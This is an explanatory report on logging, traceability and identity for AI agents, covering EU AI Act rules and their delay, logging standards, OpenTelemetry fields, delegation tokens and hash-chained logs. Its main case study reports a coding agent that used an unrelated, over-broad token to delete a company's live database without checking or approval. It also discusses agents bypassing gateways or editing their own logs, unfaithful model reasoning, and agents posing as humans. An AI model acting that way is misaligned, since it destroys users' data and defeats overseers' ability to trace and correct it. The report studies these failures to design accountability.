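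The Act also does not require anyone to record the reasons for a decision. Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and to explain, where relevant, how to collect, store and read its logs. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to disregard or override it. Neither article requires the recruiter to write down why she followed the ranking or departed from it. The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies after the decision, so an employer could comply by reconstructing the reasons months later from memory and whatever the log contains. Such an explanation is weaker evidence than a note written on the day of the decision.

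### Two unfinished standards

Companies will look to technical standards to learn what "appropriate" means. Standards are voluntary, but when the EU cites one in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. There are two standards for logging, one international and one European. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one adapts it to the AI Act. This division reflects a 1991 agreement between the international standards body ISO and its European counterpart CEN to avoid duplicating each other's work.

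| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General requirements for logging in AI systems | Requirements that match Article 12 |
| Main contents | What triggers an entry, what it contains, how to store logs and control access | Which events serve each legal purpose, how much traceability a risk calls for, how to log biometric searches |
| Stage in June 2026 | Final draft | Public enquiry, from 28 May 2026 |

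The international draft of November 2025 describes a typical log entry as a timestamp, a label for the component or person that produced it, a code for the kind of event, the data itself and the event's severity. Three things can trigger an entry: ordinary operation, an automated check and human intervention. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, the standard concentrates on errors, including failed operations, attempts to retry them and the steps taken to recover. Such entries would help a technician find out why the recruitment software had crashed, but they would be less useful to an applicant whom the software had ranked low while working normally.

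The draft lets the company choose which events to log based on its own assessment of risk, but requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria. This limits the company's discretion, because an authority could ask the recruitment provider why it had decided that individual scores were not worth logging. The draft also instructs each organisation to identify what protection its logs need against tampering and to put it in place.

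Under the European draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must arrange for logs to be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could take far longer than six months. The draft also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so a provider of recruitment software would have to consider this requirement even if its product could not physically injure anyone.

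Under its definition of traceability, the logs must allow a provider or authority to verify that the system worked like the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A recruitment system's log could meet that requirement without explaining why one candidate was ranked 212th. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would also cover human approvals.

In September 2026, a European standards directory still listed ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* as a final draft and CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* as a draft. A commercial standards catalogue gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date for the CEN/CENELEC standard and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of the ISO/IEC standard. If both are published on those dates, providers of stand-alone systems will have about six months to apply them before the logging duty begins.

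### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The logging rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the first deadline. It delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. It also removed machinery from the direct scope of the logging articles. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

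The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the regulation's preamble, keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification. The timing of the logging standards supports this, since the European draft entered its public enquiry about nine weeks before the original deadline. A provider would have had to design its logs around a text that could still change, and perhaps rebuild them a year later, and in some countries it might have had no regulator to consult.

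This argument is much weaker for the face-search list. A company needs no standard to record a start time, an end time, the name of a database, an image and the names of two reviewers, and AESIA had published a worked example in December 2025. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for that list and postponed the rest. Under the general rule, logging is part of a larger compliance process in which companies first assess a system's risks and then choose which events to record, but the face-search list applies regardless of the results of that assessment.

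Records missed during the delay also cannot be created later. For example, a face search in early 2027 could lead to a wrongful arrest, and the system might have kept no log of the search. Other laws may still require some records, and a careful provider may keep them voluntarily, but the AI Act will not have required them. The preamble's claim that the amendments simplify compliance without reducing protection is hard to accept for those 16 months.

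The delay also increases the number of older systems that may never have to comply. A high-risk system that was lawfully on the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a provider that sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting the logging rules. Frequent updates may end the exemption sooner for software than for a medical device, depending on which changes the authorities consider significant. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, which the amendment left in place. Until then, a police force could keep using an older face recognition system without the log entry required of a new one.

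## Recording one agent's run step by step

An agent's log needs more fields than the log of a face search, because each step can depend on earlier ones and can change something outside the system. In one case, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software manages bookings for car rental firms. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

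According to PocketOS founder Jer Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting firm Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The agent deleted the volume with a single request to Railway, and the volume turned out to hold the live data. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

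In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms the request and reports that the firm later recovered the data. His account differs from Crane's on the backups and the tokens. Crane wrote that Railway kept backups on the same volume as the data, so they disappeared with it, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab replies that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard and that the firm also keeps copies off-site. Crane also complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project, but concedes that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

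### The run as an action log

Neither company published its logs. The table below arranges the facts from both accounts as an action log, with invented run and step numbers.

| Time | Run | Step | Parent step | Tool called | Parameters | Permission used | Result | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April, afternoon | 1 | 1 | None | Not published | Routine task in staging | Not published | Login details don't match | Part of the task |
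| Not published | 1 | 2 | 1 | File search | A file unrelated to the task | Access to the user's files | Railway token found | None reported |
| Not published | 1 | 3 | 1 | Command line | Delete volume 3d2c42fb-… | The token, valid for the whole account | Request accepted | None reported |
| Not published | 1 | 4 | 3 | Railway's API | The same volume | The same token | Volume deleted, backups no longer visible | None reported |

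Without the columns for permission and approval, this would look like successful maintenance. The permission column shows that the agent used a token meant for web domains to delete a disk. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew that the token could delete anything, so a good log would give the token's actual scope as well as its intended purpose.

### Spans and traces

In monitoring software, a span is the record of one operation. Each span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and a trace identifier. Every span except the first also has the identifier of its parent, the span for the operation that started it. Spans with the same trace identifier make up a trace, which here is the agent's whole run. To rebuild the run, a reader starts with the span that has no parent, puts its children beneath it in order of start time, and does the same for each child.

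Timestamps alone would be enough for a run this simple, but they become unreliable when an agent runs several commands at once or when two computers' clocks are out of sync. If Railway's clock were two seconds slow, step 4 could appear to come before step 3, but the parent link would still show which request caused the deletion.

A parent link doesn't show where a step got its information. Step 3 used the token from step 2, but both are children of step 1 because the agent's program started them. A reader would discover the connection only by finding the same token in step 2's result and step 3's permission.

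A trace also breaks off if a request to another company doesn't carry the trace identifier. Both accounts include the agent's command, which contains the token and the deletion instruction but no trace identifier. Railway's own record of the request would therefore not have been linked to the agent's run, and an investigator would have had to match the two by the time, the token and the volume number.

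OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has conventions for naming these fields. The table combines the project's general fields for spans with those in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. "Opt-in" means the software leaves the field empty unless someone switches it on.

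| Column in the action log | OpenTelemetry field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end time of the span | Part of every span |
| Run | Trace identifier, plus `gen_ai.conversation.id` for the session | The session identifier applies when available |
| Step | Span identifier, plus `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | The tool-call identifier is recommended |
| Parent step | Parent span identifier | Part of every span except the first |
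| Tool called | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Parameters | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Opt-in |
| Permission used | None | |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, or `error.type` after a failure | The result is opt-in, the error type required |
| Human approval | None | |

With OpenTelemetry's default settings, a trace of the PocketOS run could show that the agent used a command-line tool and that the command finished without an error. It would not contain the command itself or the volume's number. OpenTelemetry leaves out such content because it may be sensitive and expensive to store. That is sensible for a programmer investigating why an application is slow, but it would give someone investigating the agent's actions very little information about what it did.

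The fields missing from the conventions reflect the same priorities. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, an essay on a company's website, points out that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act. A company can add its own fields for permission and approval, but another company may name them differently. The conventions could also still change. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release.

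### Where to put the recorder

The contents of a log also depend on where the recorder sits.

| Place | What it could have captured at PocketOS | What it would have missed | Could the agent alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | The instructions, the model's text, each tool call and the reply | Events inside Railway, and anything a script did after the agent started it | Yes, if it can edit the log or the settings |
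| At a gateway for tool calls | Every call that passed through the gateway, and the permission used | The deletion, unless command-line calls also passed through | Not normally, but it could bypass the gateway |
| In the operating system | The opening of the token file and the start of the deletion command | The task, the model's reasoning and events inside Railway | Only with administrator rights |
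| At the service acted upon | The request, the token, the volume and what happened to the backups | The task, the file search and the fact that an agent sent the request | Only if its token gave it control of Railway's logs |

A recorder inside the agent program is the easiest to install. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can produce many of OpenTelemetry's fields, according to documentation from Honeycomb, a monitoring company. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a recorder that writes an entry before each action, another afterwards, and a third kind if the action fails. The first entry is important because it is the only one written if the program crashes halfway through an action. But a coding agent often has the same file permissions as its user, so it may be able to edit a log on the same machine or turn the recorder off.

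A gateway is a separate program that an agent's tool calls pass through. It can check the agent's permission and refuse a call as well as record it. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a system of agents built for a lender with the recorder at the gateway, and names bypassing as the main practical weakness. An agent that calls a service directly, or runs a script that does, leaves no entry at the gateway. Cursor did something similar at PocketOS. Railway had a server that offered agents a fixed set of tools, but the agent wrote its own request and sent it straight to Railway's API, so a recorder on that server would have shown no activity.

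An operating system such as Linux can log each program that starts, with its arguments, and each file a program opens. At PocketOS, where the token was on the user's machine, these logs would have recorded both the search and the deletion command, whichever route the agent took. They would also have included thousands of entries about ordinary programs, and would not have recorded why the agent opened that particular file.

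Railway was best placed to record the result, because the agent's side could show only that Railway had accepted the request, and only Railway could see what happened to the backups. But Abdelwahab says that Railway's API treated the request like any command from a person or an automated script, so its log alone would probably not have shown that an agent was involved. The most useful pair of records is a full transcript from the agent program, copied to a machine that the agent can't write to, and the service's own log. Each fills most of the other's gaps, and the agent would have trouble altering both.

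### The agent's confession

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain its action. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this reply as an admission on the record.

The agent's reply is weaker evidence than that, because a language model answers such a question by generating new text from the conversation so far. The agent could draw on the command it had sent, but it had no separate record of why it had chosen it. The question was also likely to prompt an apology. The agent stretched the facts when it quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, because a request to Railway is not a git command.

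Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than a later explanation, but it can be misleading. Ojewale and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and others in which the correct answer to every example question shown to the models was "A". This made the models more likely to answer "A" to new questions, but they didn't mention the pattern in their written reasoning and often gave plausible arguments for wrong answers.

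An investigator can still check some of an agent's stated reasons against a log. The agent said that it had "guessed", which no log could confirm, but it also said that it had not read Railway's documentation. A complete log could confirm that, because reading the documentation would have required a tool call.

Running the model again might not settle the matter either. Models usually choose among likely next words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. Some services accept a "seed", a number that fixes the random choices, but OpenTelemetry describes requests with the same seed only as "more likely" to return the same result. The model may also have changed. A general name such as "gpt-4" can lead to a particular dated version, so OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered.

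The agent's environment also changes. Within days of the incident, Railway altered its API so that deleted volumes can be recovered for 48 hours, so the same command would now have a different result. Investigators could run the agent many times in a copy of the original environment to estimate how often it deletes the volume, but they would still need the log to know what happened on 24 April.

### Adding the human decisions

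A complete action log of the PocketOS run would not explain how such a powerful token came to be in that file. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose would include decisions such as creating the token, storing it, and giving the agent access to the files.

Their design has three layers. In the first, small pieces of software called emitters report events from the tools that a company already uses for training, releasing and running models. People report their decisions through a form or a command, and the design distinguishes three kinds:

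- an approval, for example to release a model or extend it to more customers
- a risk waiver, which allows a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose
- an attestation, which is a statement that something is true, such as that the company has a licence for its data

Each decision has an owner, a reason, a scope, any conditions, and references to supporting documents. The second layer stores all the events in order and links them so later changes can be detected. The third layer lets an auditor check those links, filter the events for one model or release, and export the relevant part. The system can also record who looked at the evidence.

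Every event has the same core fields, including a time, an actor, an event type, and identifiers for the model, dataset and release. An industry can add its own rules, such as requiring approval before any release. Companies that don't want to share their logs can exchange signed references to particular entries. An auditor can then confirm that a supplier's record exists and matches the customer's without reading all of it.

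The core fields don't include a run number or a parent step, because the design mainly follows a model through training, release and settings changes. To use the design for PocketOS, a company would have to add the trace identifier to the details of each event. An auditor could then follow the records from the deletion back to the approval for the token.

Even so, that approval might have misled the auditor. PocketOS believed the token was only for managing domains, so an honest entry from April 2026 would have given the wrong scope. A record of a decision shows what people believed when they made it, which helps establish responsibility, but an auditor would also need Railway's record of the token's actual powers.

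The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists auditability as one of ten principles for managing agents. It defines an agent as auditable if authorised parties can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, both during a run and afterwards. Developers should log the agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, as well as its reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. Users should be able to inspect what an agent did for them, so that they have some oversight without having to approve every step.

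This is much more than OpenTelemetry captures by default, and it creates a security problem. Bengio and colleagues also warn that logs can contain sensitive parameters and so become a target for attackers. The full parameters of the PocketOS command included a working token for the company's whole Railway account, and a recorder that saved them unchanged would have put another copy of that token in the log. Storing the token's identifier and scope without the secret itself would be safer.

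### When a lender must give reasons

US credit law makes it harder to leave reasons out of a log. A lender that refuses an applicant must state its main reasons, and under Regulation B these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Guda and colleagues note that in May 2025 the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on applying this rule to AI, but that the rule still stands.

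The system checks applicants' identities for a consumer credit product. One agent coordinates four others, which verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data, check which payment policies apply, and decide whether the applicant needs further checks. The coordinating agent then recommends that the lender pass, refer or reject the application.

Suppose a lender's multi-agent system recommends rejecting an applicant because it could not verify their address. The document agent might have misread a scan, the credit bureau might have had an old address, or the policy agent might have retrieved an outdated rule. The final recommendation doesn't show the lender which of these happened, and each agent's log covers only its part of the work. The messages between the agents show what information each one passed on, so Guda and colleagues made those messages the main unit of evidence.

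The messages are useful only if the lender can find the right ones. In the first version of the system, the logs were not linked to individual applications. The team then required every tool call to include a case number. Unlike a trace identifier, which usually covers a single run, a case number can also connect the run to a later human review and the refusal letter. The lender's internal auditors could then reconstruct all the tool calls for any application from its case number alone.

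In Guda and colleagues' reference version of the design, software checks the record before a decision becomes final. Every event has a sequence number, so a missing event leaves a gap. If the record has a gap or lacks the policy that the agents applied, the application goes to a human reviewer. The paper includes a proof that a case passes this check exactly when its record meets five conditions, including that the agents used only permitted tools and approved policies. But the proof assumes that no tool call bypasses the gateway and that nobody alters the log. It also doesn't show that the decision was right.

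A failure in the real system illustrates that last point. The lender had dropped an identity check for some applicants, but the new policy was still waiting for approval, and the agents kept applying the old one. Internal auditors discovered this, not the system's monitoring. The whole account comes from the people who built the system, and the lender's audit records are confidential.

Another difficulty with the legal test is that the messages show which facts reached the coordinating agent, but not how much weight its model gave to each of them. The model's own explanation is not reliable evidence of that weighting, for the same reason that the PocketOS confession was unreliable. A lender could meet the test more easily if it used agents to gather the facts and a fixed rule to make the decision, because it could then read the reasons for a refusal from the rule.

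### Storage and speed

None of these sources reports measurements of the extra time or storage its design needs. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version and call the overhead modest, but give no timings or file sizes. OpenTelemetry warns of high storage costs but gives no figure. Guda and colleagues calculate from formulas that the extra work grows in proportion to the number of steps in a case, and that the time to retrieve one case doesn't depend on how many others are in the log.

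Saving an agent's full input at every step can create a storage problem. A model has no memory between calls, so an agent program typically resends the whole conversation at each step. If each step adds 4 kilobytes of text, a run of 100 steps produces 400 kilobytes. A recorder that saves the full input each time stores 4 kilobytes at the first step, 8 at the second and 400 at the last, for a total of about 20 megabytes, or 50 times as much. Saving each message once and referring back to it avoids most of this duplication.

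How much recording slows an agent depends on whether the agent has to wait for the recorder. The design from Guda and colleagues saves an entry before each action, so a slow log would slow the agent. They expect the delay to be small compared with the time spent waiting for outside services. Adding the log did take up programmers' time, because the team had to modify and retest every existing tool before it could carry a case number.

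## Identifying the agent and the person behind it

A log usually identifies who made a request by the credential sent with it, such as a login or an API token. At PocketOS, Railway's log could have led an investigator to the company that owned the token, but an employee, a script or a thief could have used the same token. An agent identifier would help distinguish the agent from all three.

### Borrowed logins

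According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two security specialists at the US standards agency, people commonly share their own passwords with agents. The service an agent logs in to then records everything the agent does under the user's name. Running an agent on a laptop under the user's account has the same effect, because the computer attributes the agent's commands to the user. A static API key is even less reliable for identifying who acted, since anyone with a copy can use it, and companies often leave such keys in configuration files and logs.

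Sharing a login with an agent hurts both sides in a dispute. Suppose a shop's records show that a customer with a shared login ordered 30 shirts. She can't prove that the agent placed the order if it did, and the shop can't disprove her story if she placed it herself and blames the agent.

Agents also hand work to other agents, forming chains. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) observe in *Who Governs the Machine?* that agents pass credentials along these chains with little cryptographic verification, and that organisations rarely decide who is accountable for each link. The service at the end of the chain may receive only the identity of the last agent, or only the login of the user who made the original request.

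### What the identifier refers to

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one user and one history. A model's name is too broad for an investigation because many sessions run on the same model, and one of them may misbehave because of its user's instructions, an attack or a malfunction. Other existing labels also have gaps.

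| Label | What it tells apart | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | One AI system from another | Which session acted, and for whom |
| User account | One customer from another | Whether the customer or an agent acted |
| API token | One customer or device from another, at one service | What the same agent did at other services |
| Instance identifier | One session from another | The user's name, unless somebody links it |

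The simplest identifier has one part for the system and one for the instance, for example `assistant-4:7f3a`. The company that runs the agent would issue the identifier and attach other information to it. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest starting with a description of the system, a link to its past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that this one started or that started it. They would add the user's identity only in high-stakes settings, such as work on critical infrastructure.

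The company also needs rules for when one instance becomes two. Under the proposal, a saved chat keeps its identifier when the user reopens it. If the user regenerates an answer and continues both versions of the conversation, each version gets a new identifier with a link to the original. A user could evade these rules by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

In one example from Chan, Kolt and colleagues, a user's agent starts several sub-agents, perhaps at different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The phone company saves each sub-agent's identifier with its call records. When victims complain, the police take the identifiers to the AI companies, with a warrant if necessary, and follow the links to the first agent and its user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede that the police might find the same user by tracing internet addresses, so identifiers might only save time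 here. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, are less confident in internet addresses because they can change and several users may share one.

### Who can look up the person

Chan, Wei and colleagues distinguish an agent's identifier from "identity binding", which means verifying who a person or company is and linking that identity to the agent. The link doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when necessary, much as an internet provider can identify a customer in a criminal investigation.

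Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more definite version, which they compare to a licence plate. Whoever is responsible for an agent enters it in a third-party registry, and the agent receives a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier", which differs from one service to the next so that two shops can't use it to match their records. A shop could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile, such as its model or its permissions. A neutral party could hold the sensitive details and disclose them only through legal process after the agent had caused harm.

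Some registries would publicly identify the person behind an agent from the start. *AICID* (2026) presents a working prototype of a registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, in which each system has a public profile page. The minimum record includes the underlying model, its version and the human operator. Naming the operator is reasonable in science, where authors normally sign their work.

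A registry's reliability also depends on how well its entries are checked. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking. One researcher found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

### How a user delegates authority

An identifier tells a shop which agent it is dealing with, but the shop also needs to know what the user has allowed. In the shirt case, the instruction not to buy never reached the shop. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a way to send it. They build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read their airline bookings. Applied to the shirt, the process would have five steps:

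1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token with information about her.
2. She registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's software does this automatically. The agent gets its own token, containing its identifier and perhaps a description of its abilities and limits.
3. She signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It permits the agent to search the shop but not to order, sets an expiry time, and tells the shop where to check whether she has withdrawn permission.
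4. The agent presents its credentials to the shop.
5. The shop verifies the signatures, confirms that the delegation token matches a valid user and a valid agent, and checks the expiry time and the permissions.

The shop would then allow the search and refuse the order. Its log could link the agent to the user and the limit she had set, which the three companies' records did not do.

The shop can enforce a ban on orders or a $30 limit, but not an instruction like "nothing that looks cheap". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate the user's wishes into fixed rules for her to approve, though they acknowledge that she may overlook a mistake in the translation. NIST adds that people who see too many approval requests start to click "allow" without thinking, so even a valid signature may be poor evidence of what the user wanted. It may also be poor evidence of who she is,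 because the design allows an email account to serve as the user's identity, and the trail then ends at an account that anyone might have opened.

### A chain with a weak link

Suppose a user named Ana wants a shirt and permits agent A to spend up to $30 on it before 6 p.m. Agent A starts sub-agent B and signs a narrower grant that lets B place one order at one shop. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect sign-in standard, would require the shop to check the whole chain of grants back to Ana. It would also bar agents from passing on more authority than they have.

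| How B places the order | Who appears in the shop's log | What limit the shop can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| With both grants and its own credential | Ana, A and B | One order, up to $30 |
| With A's credential | Ana and A | Up to $30 before 6 p.m. |
| With Ana's ordinary login | Ana | Only the limits on Ana's own account |

If B uses Ana's login and orders 30 shirts, the shop's log is the same as if Ana had ordered them herself. The shop never sees the $30 limit. Ana may have to change her password to stop B, which could also lock out other software that uses the same password. The agent company's transcripts might show what happened, but an investigator would first have to suspect that an agent was involved. Even if B used Ana's login to authorise a third agent, C, with proper credentials of its own, the shop would see a valid grant from Ana to C and no sign of A or B.

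Existing technology handles the first link, from user to agent, better than the rest. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes access tokens with separate fields for the user and the agent. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the standards, says OAuth assumes that a person consents on the spot and delegates to a single piece of software. As of April 2026, the review found no widely deployed token format that would let a service cryptographically verify a longer chain of delegation.

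### Standards and practice in 2026

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began consulting on agent identity in February 2026. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to connect an agent to a human, how to handle delegated authority, and how to log an agent's actions so that nobody can alter the record or deny the actions. NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. The first project would cover agents inside organisations and exclude outside agents from untrusted sources, so it would be of little help to a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent.

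The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's notice for a conference session on 10 November. The notice still called the demonstration project "planned", and the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for super intelligence), still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments" that month. Related work has moved faster. NIST (2026) completed general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September, and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), a post on design principles, followed in October.

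PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said US government agencies had no unified system for establishing an AI agent's identity.

Of the 30 commercial agents that Staufer and colleagues reviewed for their index, 21 did not disclose that they were automated, according to Particle.news' *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy*. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that at least six used techniques that made them look like human visitors.

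DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, found that 80 per cent of agents identified themselves only by a user-agent string, a line of text in a web request. A published string helps a website recognise an honest agent, but an impostor can copy it. Although DataDome benefits from alarming figures, the index also found that few agents publish details a website could check.

### Home-run agents, stolen credentials and copies

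Someone who runs an agent at home on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, has no AI company to issue the agent an identifier. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest an automated issuing service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which made it easy for websites to get security certificates. But if the service gave identifiers to anyone who asked, the identifiers would show only that two requests came from the same agent. Finding the owner would also require an identity check by a registry, or perhaps by a cloud company if the owner rented the computer.

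The owner could also leave the identifier off and let the agent pose as a person. In a talk, *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, Alan Chan suggested that websites could adapt their anti-bot software to turn away agents without a valid identifier, though he called enforcement an open question. The software would have to distinguish agents from people, which is difficult because some commercial agents already imitate human visitors. Identifiers are therefore likely to work best at services that already check their customers' identities, such as banks, and worst on the open web.

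A stolen credential is more dangerous than a missing one because the log then points to an innocent person. NIST recommends credentials that expire quickly, permit only what the task needs and work at only one service. It also recommends making the sender prove that it holds a secret key, so that a copied token is useless by itself. The key requirement doesn't help if an attacker hijacks the agent while it is running, since the agent still has its key and its requests pass every check.

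The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes tying each agent's identity to a signature of its current code and model and checking it before every critical operation. That should expose altered software, but malicious text on a web page can redirect an agent without changing its code. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that overreliance on identifiers could lead to false accusations against users who lack the expertise to defend themselves. They advise investigators not to treat an identifier as conclusive evidence.

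Copying also makes agents harder to identify. Hadfield and colleagues point out that agents can split, multiply and merge, and that an identity system may have to handle some that exist for 20 milliseconds and others that last 20 years. If a thousand copies share an identifier, investigators can't tell from the log which one did the damage. Separate identifiers would require the registry to issue a thousand of them and record which copy came from which. The person responsible is easier to find than the copy, because every grant should lead back to the same user.

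One person can also use copies to pose as a crowd. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it through fake accounts. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an experimental proposal for an internet standard, would tie each agent's identity to a piece of hardware, partly to make it harder to mass-produce identities. A registry could instead give each person one pseudonym per service that covers all their agents. Spotify would then see that one customer was behind the accounts without learning his name.

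### Anonymity and lawful requests

An identifier can expose a person even if no name is attached. Chan, Kolt and colleagues compare it to a cookie that tracks someone across websites, and note that the times and details of an agent's activities may be enough to identify its user. South and colleagues acknowledge that an identity provider such as Google could see which services a user's agents visit. As partial remedies, they suggest pairwise pseudonyms or credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs.

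If a hospital employee used an agent to tell journalists about dangerous treatment, the registry that Hadfield and colleagues propose would keep her name from the newspaper, and from her employer unless the employer obtained a legal order. It would not protect her from a hacker who broke into the registry or a government that abused its powers. Chan, Wei and colleagues warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can discourage whistleblowers. Hadfield and colleagues say their scheme needs no new legislation. Without it, the registry's duty to reveal her name would depend on existing disclosure laws, which differ between countries.

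The registry could offer more protection by certifying only that a real person is responsible for the agent. A phone company could then still block a scammer's agents, but the victims could not find out whom to sue.

Chan, Kolt and colleagues would instead have services require identifiers only in some situations, and single out large payments and contact with people. They say that services should still admit agents without identifiers, perhaps with a cap on their requests. This would protect someone who uses an agent to search the web anonymously. It would do less for the hospital employee, because she needs to contact people, as scammers do.

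A volume threshold, like the one for futures traders, would separate most of these cases by requiring an identifier for ten thousand phone calls but not for one message to a newspaper. A scammer could stay below the threshold by dividing the calls among many agents, so the phone company would still need a way to tell that the agents had the same owner.

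## Making a log that cannot be quietly changed

An agent identifier in a log is good evidence only if nobody has edited the entry since. The company that runs an agent usually holds its log, and may have a reason to change it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore recommends that deployers make agents' logs tamper-evident. An investigator needs a log with four properties:

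- **Unaltered:** the entries are the same as when the software wrote them.
- **Complete:** every relevant action has an entry.
- **True when written:** each entry matches what happened.
- **Readable by the right people:** an investigator with a right to see an entry can open it, and outsiders can't.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of website certificates, is the largest working example of tamper-evident logging. A certificate is a signed file that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. Any of the many certification authorities that browsers trust can issue one for any website. In 2011 attackers broke into one of these authorities, the Dutch company DigiNotar, forged a certificate for Google's sites and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Cloudflare (2025), which runs some of the logs, reports that a team at Google developed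 the system in 2013 after this and similar attacks. The logs have since recorded more than 17 billion certificates.

A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log and gets a signed promise that the log will include it. Chrome, Safari and Firefox reject certificates without the evidence their policies require, such as proof of submission to two independent logs. Organisations called monitors read the logs continuously, so a website's owner can discover a certificate they never requested. The logs don't prevent forgery. The technical standard, *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), leaves it to the people who find a suspect certificate to have it revoked.

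### A chain of three actions

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Suppose a company's agent receives an invoice for £400 and pays ten times that amount. The hashes in this log are invented and shortened.

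| Entry | Action | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 118, for £400 | 0000 | 8f3a |
| 2 | Paid the supplier £4,000 | 8f3a | c27e |
| 3 | Marked invoice 118 as paid | c27e | 51d9 |

If the company changes the payment in entry 2 to £400, the hash of that entry becomes, say, 0b64. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, c27e, so an auditor who recalculates the hashes finds a mismatch. Ojewale and colleagues built software that runs this check and reports the position of the first entry that doesn't match.

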